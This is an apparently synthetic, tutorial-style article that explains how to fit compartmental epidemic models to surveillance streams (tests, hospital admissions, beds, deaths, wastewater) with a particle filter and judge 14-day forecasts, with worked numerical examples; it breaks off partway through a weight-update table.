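# Fitting an epidemic model to several surveillance streams in real time, and judging its 14-day forecasts

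## Estimating an epidemic from partial daily counts

Real-time epidemic modelling means estimating the present state of an outbreak from the counts that health services report, then projecting that estimate forward to forecast the counts for the coming days. A typical user is a health agency deciding how many ward and intensive-care beds to staff over the next two weeks. The agency cannot observe infections directly, so it relies on counts of positive tests, hospital admissions, occupied beds and deaths. Each of these series, or surveillance streams, includes only some of the people infected, and only days or weeks after their infection.

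To estimate an epidemic from partial daily counts, modellers write down a model of how infections lead to further infections and to reported counts, then work out which courses of the epidemic fit the counts so far. The particle filter, also called sequential Monte Carlo, does this by running thousands of simulated epidemics in parallel and giving more weight each day to those that agree with the new data.

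### A small compartmental model

A compartmental model divides a population into groups and sets the flows between them. A common small version has four groups: susceptible people ($S$), exposed people who carry the infection but cannot yet pass it on ($E$), infectious people ($I$) and recovered people ($Rec$, which leaves the letter R free for the reproduction number). Temfack and Wyse (2024), in *A review of sequential Monte Carlo methods for real-time disease modeling*, give the equations below, written here with steps of one day:

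$$S_{t+1} = S_t - A_t, \qquad E_{t+1} = E_t + A_t - B_t$$

$$I_{t+1} = I_t + B_t - C_t, \qquad Rec_{t+1} = Rec_t + C_t$$

During the day $A_t$ people catch the infection, $B_t$ people become infectious and $C_t$ people recover. All three numbers are random. Everyone in a compartment has the same chance of leaving it, independently of the others, so the numbers follow binomial distributions:

$$A_t \sim \text{Bin}(S_t,\ 1-e^{-\lambda_t}), \quad B_t \sim \text{Bin}(E_t,\ 1-e^{-\sigma}), \quad C_t \sim \text{Bin}(I_t,\ 1-e^{-\gamma})$$

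Here $1/\sigma$ is the mean number of days between infection and infectiousness, and $1/\gamma$ is the mean infectious period. The force of infection, $\lambda_t = \beta I_t / N$, is the rate at which each susceptible person becomes infected, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $I_t / N$ is the share of the population $N$ that is currently infectious.

In one simulation, Temfack and Wyse use a population of 6,000 with $\beta = 0.45$, three days from infection to infectiousness, and five days of infectiousness. Suppose a day starts with 5,700 people susceptible, 120 exposed, 100 infectious and 80 recovered. The force of infection is 0.45 × 100/6,000 = 0.0075 per day, so the model gives about 43 new infections that day on average. About 34 exposed people become infectious and 18 infectious people recover, so the number of infectious people rises from 100 to about 116.

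The reproduction number R is the average number of people whom one infected person infects under current conditions. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. In this model R is roughly the transmission rate times the infectious period times the susceptible share, $R = (\beta/\gamma)(S/N)$, or 2.25 × 0.95 ≈ 2.1 in the example. The formula is exact only for short time steps, because steps of a whole day stretch the infectious period slightly. When everyone is susceptible, R is called the basic reproduction number, R0. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) estimated that R0 for COVID-19 in England was 2.8 and that R was 0.88 midway through the second national lockdown. They calculated that without the immunity left by the first wave, the same contact rates would have given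 an R of 1.05, so the epidemic would have been growing during the lockdown.

Working models refine the infectious group. Storvik, Diz-Lois Palomares and colleagues (2023), in *A sequential Monte Carlo approach to estimate a time varying reproduction number*, separate presymptomatic, symptomatic and asymptomatic infectious people in Norway, and relate R to the transmission rate by

$$R_t = \beta_t\left(\frac{1-p_a+p_a r_a}{\gamma} + \frac{(1-p_a)\,r_p}{\kappa}\right)$$

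where $p_a$ is the share of infections without symptoms, $r_a$ and $r_p$ are the relative infectiousness of asymptomatic and presymptomatic people, and $1/\kappa$ is the length of the presymptomatic stage. The bracket is the average number of infectious days per infected person, with less infectious days counting for less.

Planning beds takes further compartments. Li, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Epidemiology and Acute Care Need Monitoring and Forecasting for COVID-19*, built a model for the Canadian province of Saskatchewan in which some people with early symptoms develop complications and enter either a ward or intensive care, and patients in both places may die. They also weight the force of infection by behaviour: people with symptoms or a diagnosis mix less than others, and hospital patients do not mix at all. If $Y$ people are in the early symptomatic stage, which lasts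 $t_Y$ days on average, and a fraction $f_H$ of them will need hospital, of whom a fraction $f_C$ will need intensive care, then

$$\text{intensive-care admissions per day} = \frac{f_H f_C\, Y}{t_Y}, \qquad \text{ward admissions per day} = \frac{f_H (1-f_C)\, Y}{t_Y}$$

Intensive-care patients die at a daily rate of $-\ln(1-\varphi)/t_D$, where $\varphi$ is the fatality rate among them and $t_D$ the mean stay before death.

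Suppose 1,000 people are in a stage that lasts five days, so about 200 leave it each day. If 5% of those leaving need hospital and a fifth of those need intensive care, ten people enter hospital each day and two of them go to intensive care. The number of occupied beds, or census, also depends on how long patients stay. If each intensive-care patient stays 15 days, two admissions a day eventually fill 30 beds, and the beds stay full for some time after admissions start to fall. Li and colleagues simplify by leaving out time on a ward before or after intensive care, while Knock and colleagues include the step-down stay afterwards.

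### Why every stream is partial and late

Only a small and changing share of infected people reach hospital. Storvik and colleagues took the share in Norway to be 3.78% in February 2020 and 0.92% from June 2021. Twenty admissions therefore correspond to about 530 infections in February 2020 and about 2,200 from June 2021. An agency that still used the 2020 share in June 2021 would miss three quarters of the infections.

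The age of those infected also distorts hospital admissions as a measure of infection. In the autumn of 2020, infection in Norway spread more among younger people, who seldom need hospital care, and Storvik and colleagues found signals in the test data that were missing from the admissions data. But test counts depend on who can get tested, so the team used them only from August 2020, when testing capacity had caught up with need and the criteria for testing had settled.

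Deaths are fewer still. Knock and colleagues estimated that about 1% of infections in England were fatal at the start of the first wave, and that ratio fell as treatment improved. Many care-home residents died where they lived and never appeared in hospital admissions, and deaths in care homes peaked 13 days after deaths in hospitals. In *Real-Time Epidemic Monitoring and Forecasting of H1N1-2009 Using Influenza-Like Illness*, Ong, Chen and colleagues (2010) tracked the 2009 influenza pandemic in Singapore through 23 family-doctor clinics, about 2% of the country's total. Consultations dropped every weekend and surged afterwards, which spoiled the forecasts until the team gave each day of the week its own reporting rate.

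In the Norwegian work, a positive test came about four days after infection on average, and a hospital admission about 14 days after. The longer delay partly helps bed planners, because a two-week admissions forecast rests largely on infections that have already occurred. In a forecast made on 1 March, admissions on 8 March trace back, on average, to infections around 22 February, and admissions on 15 March to infections around 1 March. Individual delays vary, so some later admissions will come from infections still to happen. After the first few days, a forecast of positive tests depends mostly on future transmission.

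The most recent infections have not yet shown up in the hospital data, so the estimate is least certain where the forecast depends on it most. Storvik and colleagues reported the R of a week earlier as their most reliable figure.

### Prior, posterior and two kinds of interval

Bayesian statistics supplies the rule for revising an estimate when a count arrives. The *prior* is the probability given to each possible state of the epidemic before the new count. The *likelihood* is the probability of that count if a given state were true; how to write it for each stream is a matter for the observation model. Multiplying the two for every state, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the *posterior*:

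$$p(\text{state} \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid \text{state}) \times p(\text{state})$$

Suppose the number of new infections per day is constant but unknown, 2% of infections lead to hospital admission, and 25 people are admitted today. The table lists five possible values for daily infections, under the assumption that admissions vary around their expected value as a Poisson distribution, the simplest model for random counts.

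| Infections per day | Expected admissions | Prior | Likelihood of 25 admissions | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| 800 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.0092 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.0446 | 0.424 |
| 1,200 | 24 | 0.20 | 0.0779 | 0.371 |
| 1,400 | 28 | 0.10 | 0.0673 | 0.160 |

The count of 25 fits 1,200 infections a day best, but 1,000 remains the most probable value because its prior probability was twice that of 1,200. The values 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 together have 95.5% of the posterior probability, so 1,000 to 1,400 infections a day is a 95% *credible interval*, a range that contains the unknown quantity with the stated probability, given the model and the prior.

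The credible interval for the *expected* number of admissions tomorrow is 20 to 28, but the actual number will vary around that expected number. Including this variation gives a 95% *prediction interval* of 12 to 35. The agency has to staff for the wider range, and a chart that shows only the narrower one will make the forecast look more certain than it is. Real admissions usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, which widens the range further.

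Credible intervals depend on the prior, so Ong and colleagues warn that other people's posteriors may differ from theirs. Their early forecasts, made with vague priors and few data, greatly overpredicted the size of the Singapore epidemic. In the end, they estimated that the virus had infected about 13% of Singapore's residents (95% credible interval 9% to 19%). A separate study of antibodies in blood samples also found 13%.

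Prediction intervals can also be wrong because the model itself is wrong. *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series* (2026) describes a compartmental model of influenza admissions in US states, with a pre-hospital stage to make the delays realistic. Its forecasts followed the trend in some states but missed the onset of the epidemic in others, and its prediction intervals were generally too narrow. The usual check on prediction intervals is coverage, the share of later observations that fall inside them.

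### Estimating, forecasting and projecting

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) distinguishes the tasks by time horizon. In its *Practical Modeling Concepts for Public Health* (2026), a nowcast estimates the present burden of disease from partly reported data, a short-term forecast predicts the burden over the coming days and weeks, and a scenario model compares possible futures under different assumptions. In *Modeling across different time horizons*, CDC defines short-term forecasts as covering one to four weeks and judges their quality by how well they match later outcomes.

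Later counts can show that a forecast was wrong, but they cannot test a projection of what would happen under a policy that nobody adopts. Knock and colleagues estimated that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths in England from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400). They used reported deaths to help fit the model, but those deaths cannot be used to check that estimate. Ong and colleagues took the distinction from the demographer Nathan Keyfitz, who observed that forecasts are practically certain to be in error, while projections cannot be wrong because they are not claimed to be right. They chose to call their own numbers forecasts.

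Researchers use these terms loosely, though. Li and colleagues call their routine 14-day runs "projections", but these were forecasts, because the team started each run from the latest estimate, assumed no new policy and compared the results with later data. Their separate intervention runs, one of which halves the contact rate during an outbreak wave, are projections in Keyfitz's sense.

Even a plain forecast needs assumptions about the days ahead. Storvik and colleagues needed future values for travel between counties, imported cases and test numbers, so they reused those from the previous 21 days. If a government closes schools on the third day of such a forecast, the forecast may well be wrong, and that error still counts when the forecast is judged.

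### Where the method came from

The particle filter began in target tracking. Gordon, Salmond and Smith (1993), in *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation*, wanted to follow a moving object from noisy readings of its direction alone. The standard tool, the extended Kalman filter, approximates the posterior with a normal distribution. They instead represented it with random samples, which can take any shape, and called the result the bootstrap filter. On a test problem chosen to be difficult, the true value lay inside the Kalman filter's 95% region only about 30% of the time, while the bootstrap filter, with 500 samples, stayed close to the truth at most steps. Others were developing similar methods at about the same time. Johansen (2024), in *The Bootstrap (Particle) Filter*, points to a 1992 paper by Stewart and McCarty with essentially the same idea, and to technical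 reports by Pierre Del Moral and co-authors from 1992 and 1993.

An epidemic poses much the same problem. Its hidden state changes by non-linear rules and can be observed only through noisy measurements. In 2009 Ong and colleagues refitted a susceptible-exposed-infectious-recovered model every day with 10,000 particles and posted the forecasts on a public website. *Forecasting influenza outbreak dynamics in Melbourne from Internet search query surveillance data* describes a bootstrap filter applied to Google's search-based estimates of influenza from 2006 to 2014.

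Governments began using the method in routine reporting during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Saskatchewan model went into regular use in June 2020. From October 2020 to October 2021, it was used to produce reports several times a week for every Canadian province under a contract with the national public health agency. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health used the results of Storvik and colleagues in its weekly reports. Knock and colleagues used a related method, particle Markov chain Monte Carlo, which reruns the filter over the whole data series many times and is therefore better suited to a retrospective study than to daily updates.

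Later work has kept the sequential approach and tried to relax its assumptions. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) combines two epidemic models, reweighting them as data arrive, and applies them to influenza and COVID-19 in Ireland. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (2025) uses techniques that ocean modellers developed to update large simulations with new measurements.

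## How a model links infections to cases, tests, hospital counts and deaths

A compartmental model simulates infections, but a health agency has only reported counts. The observation model links the two by giving $p(y_t \mid x_t)$, the probability of the set of counts $y_t$ reported on day $t$ given the state of the epidemic $x_t$ that day. For each stream, it needs the share of infected people who ever appear there, the delay before they appear, and a noise distribution for the difference between expected and reported counts.

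The particle filter uses this probability to weight its simulated epidemics, so a mistake in the observation model directly affects the estimate. If the model assumes too little noise in a stream, the estimate follows that stream's errors, and if it assumes too much, the stream has little effect on the estimate.

### Cases and the number of tests

The share of infections that become reported cases depends on how much testing goes on. The Norwegian models make this share a logistic function of the number of tests. With $V_t$ tests on day $t$, testing detects an infected person with probability

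$$q_t = \frac{\exp(\pi_0 + \pi_1 V_t)}{1+\exp(\pi_0 + \pi_1 V_t)}$$

Storvik and colleagues used $\pi_0 = -1.017$ and $\pi_1 = 0.00013$, so the probability is 41% at 5,000 tests a day, 57% at 10,000 and 83% at 20,000. In their model, detected people test positive one to six days after infection, 70% of them on day four or five.

Suppose 1,000 infected people reach their testing day while laboratories are doing 10,000 tests a day. The model predicts 570 positive results on average. If testing then drops to 5,000 a day and infections stay the same, it predicts 409. A model that didn't include the number of tests would wrongly estimate that infections had fallen by 28%.

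The formula comes from Engebretsen, Diz-Lois Palomares and colleagues (2023), in *A real-time regional model for COVID-19*, who averaged the test numbers over seven days to smooth out the weekly cycle. They call it a very simple model. Detection should arguably also depend on the number of people infected, but they could not estimate more parameters without antibody surveys or similar data. The formula also doesn't cap cases at the number of tests, so 10,000 infections and 1,000 tests would give about 2,900 positive results. Norway's estimated infections peaked at about 1,300 a day, far too few to cause this problem.

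Saskatchewan's model ties detection to both quantities. Li and colleagues first set aside the tests used for hospital patients, for travellers and for people who seek care with symptoms. The remaining $V$ tests, from contact tracing and screening, find

$$I\left(1-e^{-aV/I}\right)$$

of the $I$ undiagnosed infected people, where $a$ measures how efficiently the tests find them. The table shows the number found per day when $a = 0.1$.

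| Undiagnosed infected people | 1,000 tests | 2,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 86 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 181 | 632 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 198 | 952 |

The case count follows the number of infected people when tests are plentiful and the number of tests when they are scarce. At 1,000 tests a day, a rise in infections from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only five cases. At most a fraction $a$ of these tests can be positive, however many people are infected. Li and colleagues let $a$ vary between 0.01 and 0.25 and estimated it along with the model's other unknowns. A rise in positive results could therefore come from more infections or from testing that is better targeted at infected people. Case counts alone cannot distinguish the two, so the filter also needs the hospital data.

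### Why test numbers enter as an input

Both models take the number of tests as given and predict only how many will be positive. Bayer, Fintzi and colleagues do the same in *Semi-parametric modeling of SARS-CoV-2 transmission in Orange County, California*. They multiply the number of tests by an expected positivity, which rises with new infections and with a changing parameter for how strongly testing favours people likely to be infected. In simulated epidemics, they found that methods that ignored changes in test numbers could give misleading reproduction numbers.

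Treating tests as an outcome would require a model of laboratory capacity, testing rules and staff rotas. Engebretsen and Aldrin (2024), in *Effect of testing criteria for infectious disease surveillance*, analysed daily test numbers in Norway from April to December 2020. Compared with Tuesday to Friday, laboratories did 24% more tests on Mondays, 64% fewer at weekends and 69% fewer on public holidays. Numbers rose rapidly around August, when capacity grew, and then stayed high. After allowing for these patterns, Engebretsen and Aldrin found no effect of hospital admissions, their proxy for the level of infection, so test numbers in that period apparently carried little information about the epidemic.

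That may not hold elsewhere. If people mainly seek tests because they feel ill, rising demand for tests is a sign of infection, and a model that takes test numbers as given doesn't use that information. To forecast cases, such a model also needs assumptions about future test numbers.

Test counts also don't record who gets tested. Engebretsen and Aldrin found that a weekend test was about 37% more likely to be positive than one from Tuesday to Friday. A bigger change came in the second half of 2021, when Norwegians began testing themselves at home and going to a laboratory to confirm a positive result. Laboratory positivity jumped, and a formula fitted to 2020 data would have given wrong estimates. Engebretsen and Aldrin concluded that small changes in testing rules did little harm to surveillance, but mass self-testing made the laboratory data much less useful.

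### Admissions and their delays

Hospital admissions depend less on testing policy, but they arrive later. If $I_s$ people catch the infection on day $s$, a share $h$ of them will need hospital, and $\rho_u$ is the probability of a delay of $u$ days, the expected number of admissions on day $t$ is

$$\mu_t = h \sum_{u} \rho_u\, I_{t-u}$$

Because of the delay, today's admissions depend on infections over several past weeks. A particle filter, however, needs a state that already contains everything relevant to tomorrow (the Markov property). If the state stored only today's compartments, calculating expected admissions would require each particle's whole history.

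Storvik and colleagues solved this by assigning every infected person a potential hospital admission delay on the day of infection, whether or not that person will need hospital. Each particle stores a running total of the people whose delay ends on each future day. The table shows these totals for a day with 1,000 new infections of a simplified disease, in which the delay is one, two or three days with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

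| Potential admission day | Already in the ledger | Added today | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| In two days | 250 | 500 | 750 |
| In three days | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Tomorrow, 600 infected people reach the day they would be admitted if they needed hospital. If 2% of infected people need hospital, the expected number of admissions is 12. The model then deletes the first row, moves the other two up and adds the next day's infections. The real table covers several weeks, and the model randomly draws how the infections are split between days, but the updates work the same way. The model uses a separate table for Norway's positive tests.

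The Norwegian model does not divide its compartments by age, so the team used the ages of people who had tested positive to set the changing probability of hospital admission in advance. The time from first symptoms to admission followed a negative binomial distribution, with a mean of apparently 8.87 days until August 2020 and 7.60 days afterwards.

### Intensive care, occupied beds and deaths

Intensive-care admissions repeat the calculation one level up. If a fraction $f_C$ of hospital patients need intensive care, and $g_v$ is the probability that they enter it $v$ days after admission, then

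$$\mu^C_t = f_C \sum_v g_v\, \mu_{t-v}$$

Li and colleagues leave out this extra delay. They used the health authority's data to set $f_C = 0.23$, a mean intensive-care stay of 6 days and a mean ward stay of 12 days for patients who recover.

The hospital census on a given night is the sum of all earlier admissions, each multiplied by the probability that the patient is still there. In a simple compartment, everyone leaves at the same daily rate however long they have stayed, so many patients leave very early. *Reservoir* (2026), a simulator that produces artificial epidemics for testing models, instead draws each stay from a gamma distribution with a mean of 10 days. Under that distribution, 9% of patients leave within three days, compared with 26% under a simple compartment with the same mean. After a sudden surge in admissions, a model with a simple compartment therefore predicts that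 beds will empty too soon. Modellers can correct this by splitting the compartment into two or more successive stages.

To calculate deaths, a model also needs the share of people who die and the delay before death. The Saskatchewan model assumes that 45% of intensive-care patients and 8% of ward patients die, and that nobody dies outside hospital. Where many people die in care homes, as in England's first wave, a model built this way could match the reported deaths only by putting too many patients in hospital. Bayer and colleagues avoid this by calculating deaths directly from the infectious compartment, with a fatality ratio that changes over time.

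The expected death count also depends on how deaths are dated. Bayer and colleagues counted deaths by the day they happened, so the latest weeks were incomplete, and their model multiplies the expected number of deaths by the share likely to have been reported so far. If 100 people died last week and 60% of those deaths are likely to have been reported, the expected count is 60. Other series count deaths by the day they were reported. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) compares both kinds of series for the United States. Deaths in the Johns Hopkins University series, which uses report dates, often appeared days or weeks after they occurred. Its daily counts varied so much more than counts by date of death that the simulations needed a different noise distribution for them.

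### How much noise to allow

The Poisson distribution sets the variance of a count equal to its mean, so an expected count of 100 has a standard deviation of 10. Real surveillance counts vary more, because cases come in clusters and laboratories send results in batches. The negative binomial distribution allows for this overdispersion with one extra parameter, $r$. For an expected count $x$, the probability of reporting $y$ is

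$$p(y \mid x) = \binom{y+r-1}{r-1}\, p^r (1-p)^y, \qquad p = \frac{r}{x+r}$$

The negative binomial distribution has mean $x$ and variance $x + x^2/r$. Li and colleagues set $r$ to 5. A count with mean 100 then has variance $100 + 100^2/5 = 2{,}100$ and a standard deviation of about 46.

Their paper prints $p = x/(x+r)$ instead. The mean of the distribution is $r(1-p)/p$, so the printed version has mean $r^2/x$. With $r = 5$ and 100 expected cases, the average report would be 0.25 cases, and particles with more infections would predict fewer cases. This is probably a misprint, because their published estimates follow the reported counts, and a program using the printed formula is very unlikely to have produced them. Anyone rebuilding the model should use $p = r/(x+r)$.

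With $r = 5$, the noise stays large relative to the expected count even when counts are high. The standard deviation is 55% of the expected count when that count is 10, 46% when it is 100 and 45% when it is 1,000. With a Poisson distribution, it would be only about 3% at 1,000.

Storvik and colleagues used a beta-binomial distribution, which fixes the number of people who could be counted and lets the probability of counting them vary. In the ledger example, with 600 people due and a 2% chance of admission, their setting gives a standard deviation of 5.4 around the expected 12 admissions, compared with 3.4 for a plain binomial. That is close to a negative binomial with $r = 8$, so counts carry somewhat more weight in the Norwegian model than in the Saskatchewan model. When the team allowed more noise, the estimated reproduction numbers barely changed.

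### The Saskatchewan model and its eight terms

In the Saskatchewan model, infected people pass through an exposed stage and then a presymptomatic stage, which last an average of 2.9 and 2.7 days. Then 60% develop clear symptoms and 40% have few or none, and each group passes through two more stages. Almost every stage has separate compartments for diagnosed and undiagnosed people, because diagnosed people mix less. Test results take days to arrive, so a person who tests positive moves to the diagnosed compartment of the next stage. Two further compartments hold people with one and two vaccine doses.

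The team compares this state with eight sets of data:

| Data | Matching quantity in the model | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| New reported cases | Today's diagnoses | Negative binomial |
| Cumulative reported cases | All diagnoses so far | Negative binomial |
| Cumulative intensive-care admissions | All intensive-care admissions so far | Negative binomial |
| Cumulative ward admissions | All ward admissions so far | Negative binomial |
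| Intensive-care census | People in the intensive-care compartment | Negative binomial |
| Ward census | People in the ward compartment | Negative binomial |
| Cumulative deaths | People in the death compartment | Negative binomial |
| Virus concentration in wastewater | Infected people, weighted by how much virus they shed | Gamma |

Wastewater data do not depend on people seeking tests. For this stream, the model gives a presymptomatic person a weight of 0.5, a person in the exposed or early symptomatic stage 0.2, and a person in the last stage 0.1. The gamma distribution suits concentrations, which need not be whole numbers.

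The likelihood of a particle's state is the product of the eight terms:

$$L = L_1 \times L_2 \times \cdots \times L_8$$

Suppose the reports for one day show 120 cases and 9 patients in intensive care. Particle A predicts 100 cases and 10 patients, while particle B predicts 140 cases and 6 patients. With $r = 5$, the case count is 0.97 times as probable under A as under B, so it only slightly favours B. The intensive-care count is 1.29 times as probable under A. Multiplying the two ratios gives A 0.97 × 1.29 = 1.25 times the weight of B.

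If the intensive-care count is missing that day, the model sets its term to 1 for every particle, so the ratio returns to 0.97 and depends only on the case count. Li and colleagues handle missing admissions, census and wastewater data this way, which let them run one model in provinces with different data. Entering a zero instead would be a serious error. A zero is 3,125 times as probable if the model predicts 2 patients as it is if the model predicts 30, so particles with realistic numbers of patients would lose nearly all their weight. Leaving the term out is safe only when the reason for the gap is unrelated to the count. If hospitals stop reporting because they are overwhelmed, the gap is evidence about how many patients they have.

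### When the streams share their errors

Multiplying the streams' likelihood terms is correct only if the errors in the streams are independent once the state is known. Bayer and colleagues explicitly assume that, given the true numbers of new infections and deaths, the reported cases and deaths are independent noisy measurements of them. This is plausible when a laboratory's backlog is unrelated to how another office processes death certificates. It fails when two streams include the same people, or when a factor missing from the model shifts several streams in the same direction.

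Counting the same information twice can distort the estimate. In the earlier example of 25 hospital admissions, 1,000 infections a day was the most probable value, at 42%, with 1,200 at 37%. If an agency enters the same 25 admissions a second time, the probability of 1,200 rises to 49% and that of 1,000 falls to 32%, even though the second entry adds no new information.

Entering all the data twice also makes intervals too narrow. When the data dominate the prior, the duplication halves the variance of the estimate, so a 95% interval shrinks to 71% of its proper width and contains the true value only about 83% of the time. With four copies of the data, the interval contains the true value about 67% of the time.

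Intensive-care patients are also hospital patients, so they appear in both the count of all admissions and the count of intensive-care admissions. In *Inferring Epidemics from Multiple Dependent Data via Pseudo-Marginal Methods*, Corbella, Presanis and colleagues (2022) studied this overlap in England's influenza surveillance, where all hospital trusts report intensive-care cases and a sample of them report all admissions. They simulated 1,000 epidemics and analysed each one twice, once by multiplying the two likelihoods and once with a joint likelihood that allowed for the overlap.

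In half the simulations, about one hospital patient in 1,000 appeared in both datasets, and the two analyses agreed closely. In the other half, about one in four did, and multiplying the likelihoods underestimated the variance of the transmission parameters in all 500 epidemics.

That result applied when the researchers fixed the severity parameters at their true values. When they also estimated these, the difference for the transmission parameters largely disappeared. Multiplying the likelihoods then made the estimated share of hospital patients who need intensive care *less* certain than it should have been in every high-overlap epidemic. The overlap shows directly how many admitted patients went on to intensive care, and multiplying the likelihoods leaves out this information.

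The remedy of Corbella and colleagues is to write the joint probability as a chain:

$$p(\text{admissions},\ \text{intensive care}) = p(\text{intensive care}) \times p(\text{admissions} \mid \text{intensive care})$$

They estimate the last factor by simulation, which takes much more computing. The chain also works in the other direction, and is simple when the counts are complete. If 40 people enter hospital and 23% usually need intensive care, 9.2 are expected to need it, however many infections led to those admissions. The intensive-care count then helps estimate the share of admissions that need intensive care, but adds no new evidence about infections.

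Saskatchewan counts ward and intensive-care patients separately, so no patient is counted twice in the same night's census. But the same people still appear on successive nights. With a mean stay of 6 days, about 85% of tonight's intensive-care patients will still be there tomorrow, so a model that underestimates their number tonight will probably underestimate it tomorrow. Modellers can handle this by predicting each night's census as the previous night's reported census plus admissions minus departures.

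Shared causes are harder to deal with. If an outbreak reaches nursing homes, admissions, occupied beds and deaths all rise above the model's predictions, and the product counts these as independent signs of more infections. The remedy is to include the shared cause in the state. Li and colleagues do this by letting the share of symptomatic people who need hospital care change from day to day, but only between 4% and 6%. Since 60% of infected people in the model have clear symptoms, this is 2.4% to 3.6% of all infections. The Norwegian share varied fourfold over a similar period, so this range looks narrow.

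Four of the eight terms in the Saskatchewan model's likelihood use cumulative counts. If a laboratory wrongly reports 50 extra cases on day 10, those cases remain in the total on every later day, and the likelihood counts the same error each time. Even when daily errors are independent, the errors in successive totals are strongly correlated. By day 20, the correlation between the error in one day's total and the error in the next is about 0.98.

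In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels. They fitted a model without random variation to the weekly counts and then to the running totals. Both fits estimated the basic reproduction number fairly accurately on average, but with running totals, the 99% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. Running totals also look smooth, so the fitted model greatly underestimated the noise in the data.

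The 25% figure does not apply directly to the Saskatchewan model, which has random variation and a fixed noise level. With $r = 5$, a single running total constrains the model only to within about 45%, which gives some protection against repeated counts. But the filter applies the term every day. If the model's total stays off by the same proportion for 30 days, the 30 terms together constrain it as tightly as one measurement with an error of about 8%. Wide noise is also a crude protection, because it weakens the genuine daily counts as much as the repeated ones.

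King and colleagues recommend fitting models to daily or weekly counts and never to running totals. For Saskatchewan, that would mean dropping cumulative cases, since new cases are already in the likelihood, and replacing the other three totals with daily admissions and deaths. A running total keeps the model from drifting away from the overall size of the epidemic, but daily counts contain the same information, and the filter uses each of them once.

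Li and colleagues note that they use hospital admissions both to drive the model and in the likelihood, which is circular in principle. As they describe it, the model subtracts reported admissions from total tests to find how many tests remain for other people, but its hospital patients still come from its own infections. If the model instead copied reported admissions into its hospital compartments, every particle would match them and the agreement would mean nothing. When 10 of 1,000 tests go to new patients, the effect of the subtraction on the estimate must be small. It is also easy to remove, by subtracting each particle's predicted admissions instead of the reported number.

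## How the particle filter updates the estimate each day

Each particle in a particle filter is a simulated epidemic with its own number of people in every compartment, its own schedule of future admissions and its own value of R. The weighted particles approximate the posterior distribution. For example, the estimated number of infectious people is the weighted average over all particles, and its 95% credible interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th weighted percentile.

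### The daily cycle

Let $x_t^{(i)}$ be the state of particle $i$ on day $t$, $W_t^{(i)}$ its weight and $M$ the number of particles. The modellers draw the starting states from the prior and give each particle the weight $1/M$. When the counts $y_t$ arrive, the filter goes through five steps:

1. Propagate. Run every particle forward one day with the compartmental model. The random numbers of infections and recoveries differ between particles, so the particles spread out.
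2. Weight. Multiply each particle's previous weight by the probability of today's counts given its new state:

$$w_t^{(i)} = W_{t-1}^{(i)}\; p(y_t \mid x_t^{(i)})$$

3. Normalise. Divide by the total so that the weights add up to 1:

$$W_t^{(i)} = \frac{w_t^{(i)}}{\sum_j w_t^{(j)}}$$

4. Resample. Draw $M$ particles from the current set, with probabilities equal to their weights, and reset every weight to $1/M$. Particles with large weights usually leave several copies, and those with very small weights usually leave none.
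5. Store. Save the particles and weights as the starting point for tomorrow.

This is the bootstrap filter of Gordon and colleagues. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) points out that it needs only a program that can simulate the epidemic and a formula for the probability of the counts. That suited the Norwegian team, whose epidemic model was a computer program with no usable formula for the probability of moving from one state to another.

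Step 4 resets the weights because resampling has already turned each particle's weight into a number of copies. A filter that also kept the old weights would count yesterday's data twice. The algorithm that Storvik and colleagues print resamples every day but still multiplies by the previous weight, which is probably a slip in the notation. *Efficient real-time monitoring of an emerging influenza epidemic* (Birrell, Wernisch and colleagues, 2016) includes the reset explicitly.

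Two numbers show how well the filter is working. The first is the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \big(W_t^{(i)}\big)^2}$$

which equals $M$ when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Many filters skip the resampling step unless the effective sample size has fallen below half the number of particles, because every round of resampling adds some random error. They carry the unequal weights over to the next day instead.

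The second is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model gave to today's counts before they arrived. The filter estimates it as the sum of the weights before normalising, and adds up the logarithms to get a running total:

$$\hat p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}) = \sum_i w_t^{(i)}, \qquad \log \hat p(y_{1:t}) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \log \hat p(y_s \mid y_{1:s-1})$$

The marginal likelihood can show a failure that the effective sample size does not show. If every particle predicts 2 admissions and 30 people are admitted, the weights stay equal and the effective sample size is at its maximum. But with Poisson noise, the marginal likelihood for that day is below $10^{-24}$.

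Modellers also use the running total to compare versions of a model, though it contains random error. In five runs of one model with 5,000 particles, Storvik and colleagues obtained totals between −3,014.2 and −3,006.7. A difference of two or three units between single runs of two models would therefore be weak evidence that one is better.

### One update by hand

Suppose a filter has three particles with equal weights, and hospitals report 10 admissions and one death. The table shows how the filter updates the weights, assuming Poisson noise, first from admissions alone and then from both streams.

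| Particle | Predicted admissions | Probability of 10 | Weight from admissions | Predicted deaths | Probability of 1 | Weight from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.0053 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.03 |
| B | 8 | 0.0993 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.68 |
| C | 12 | 0.1048 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.149 | 0.29 |

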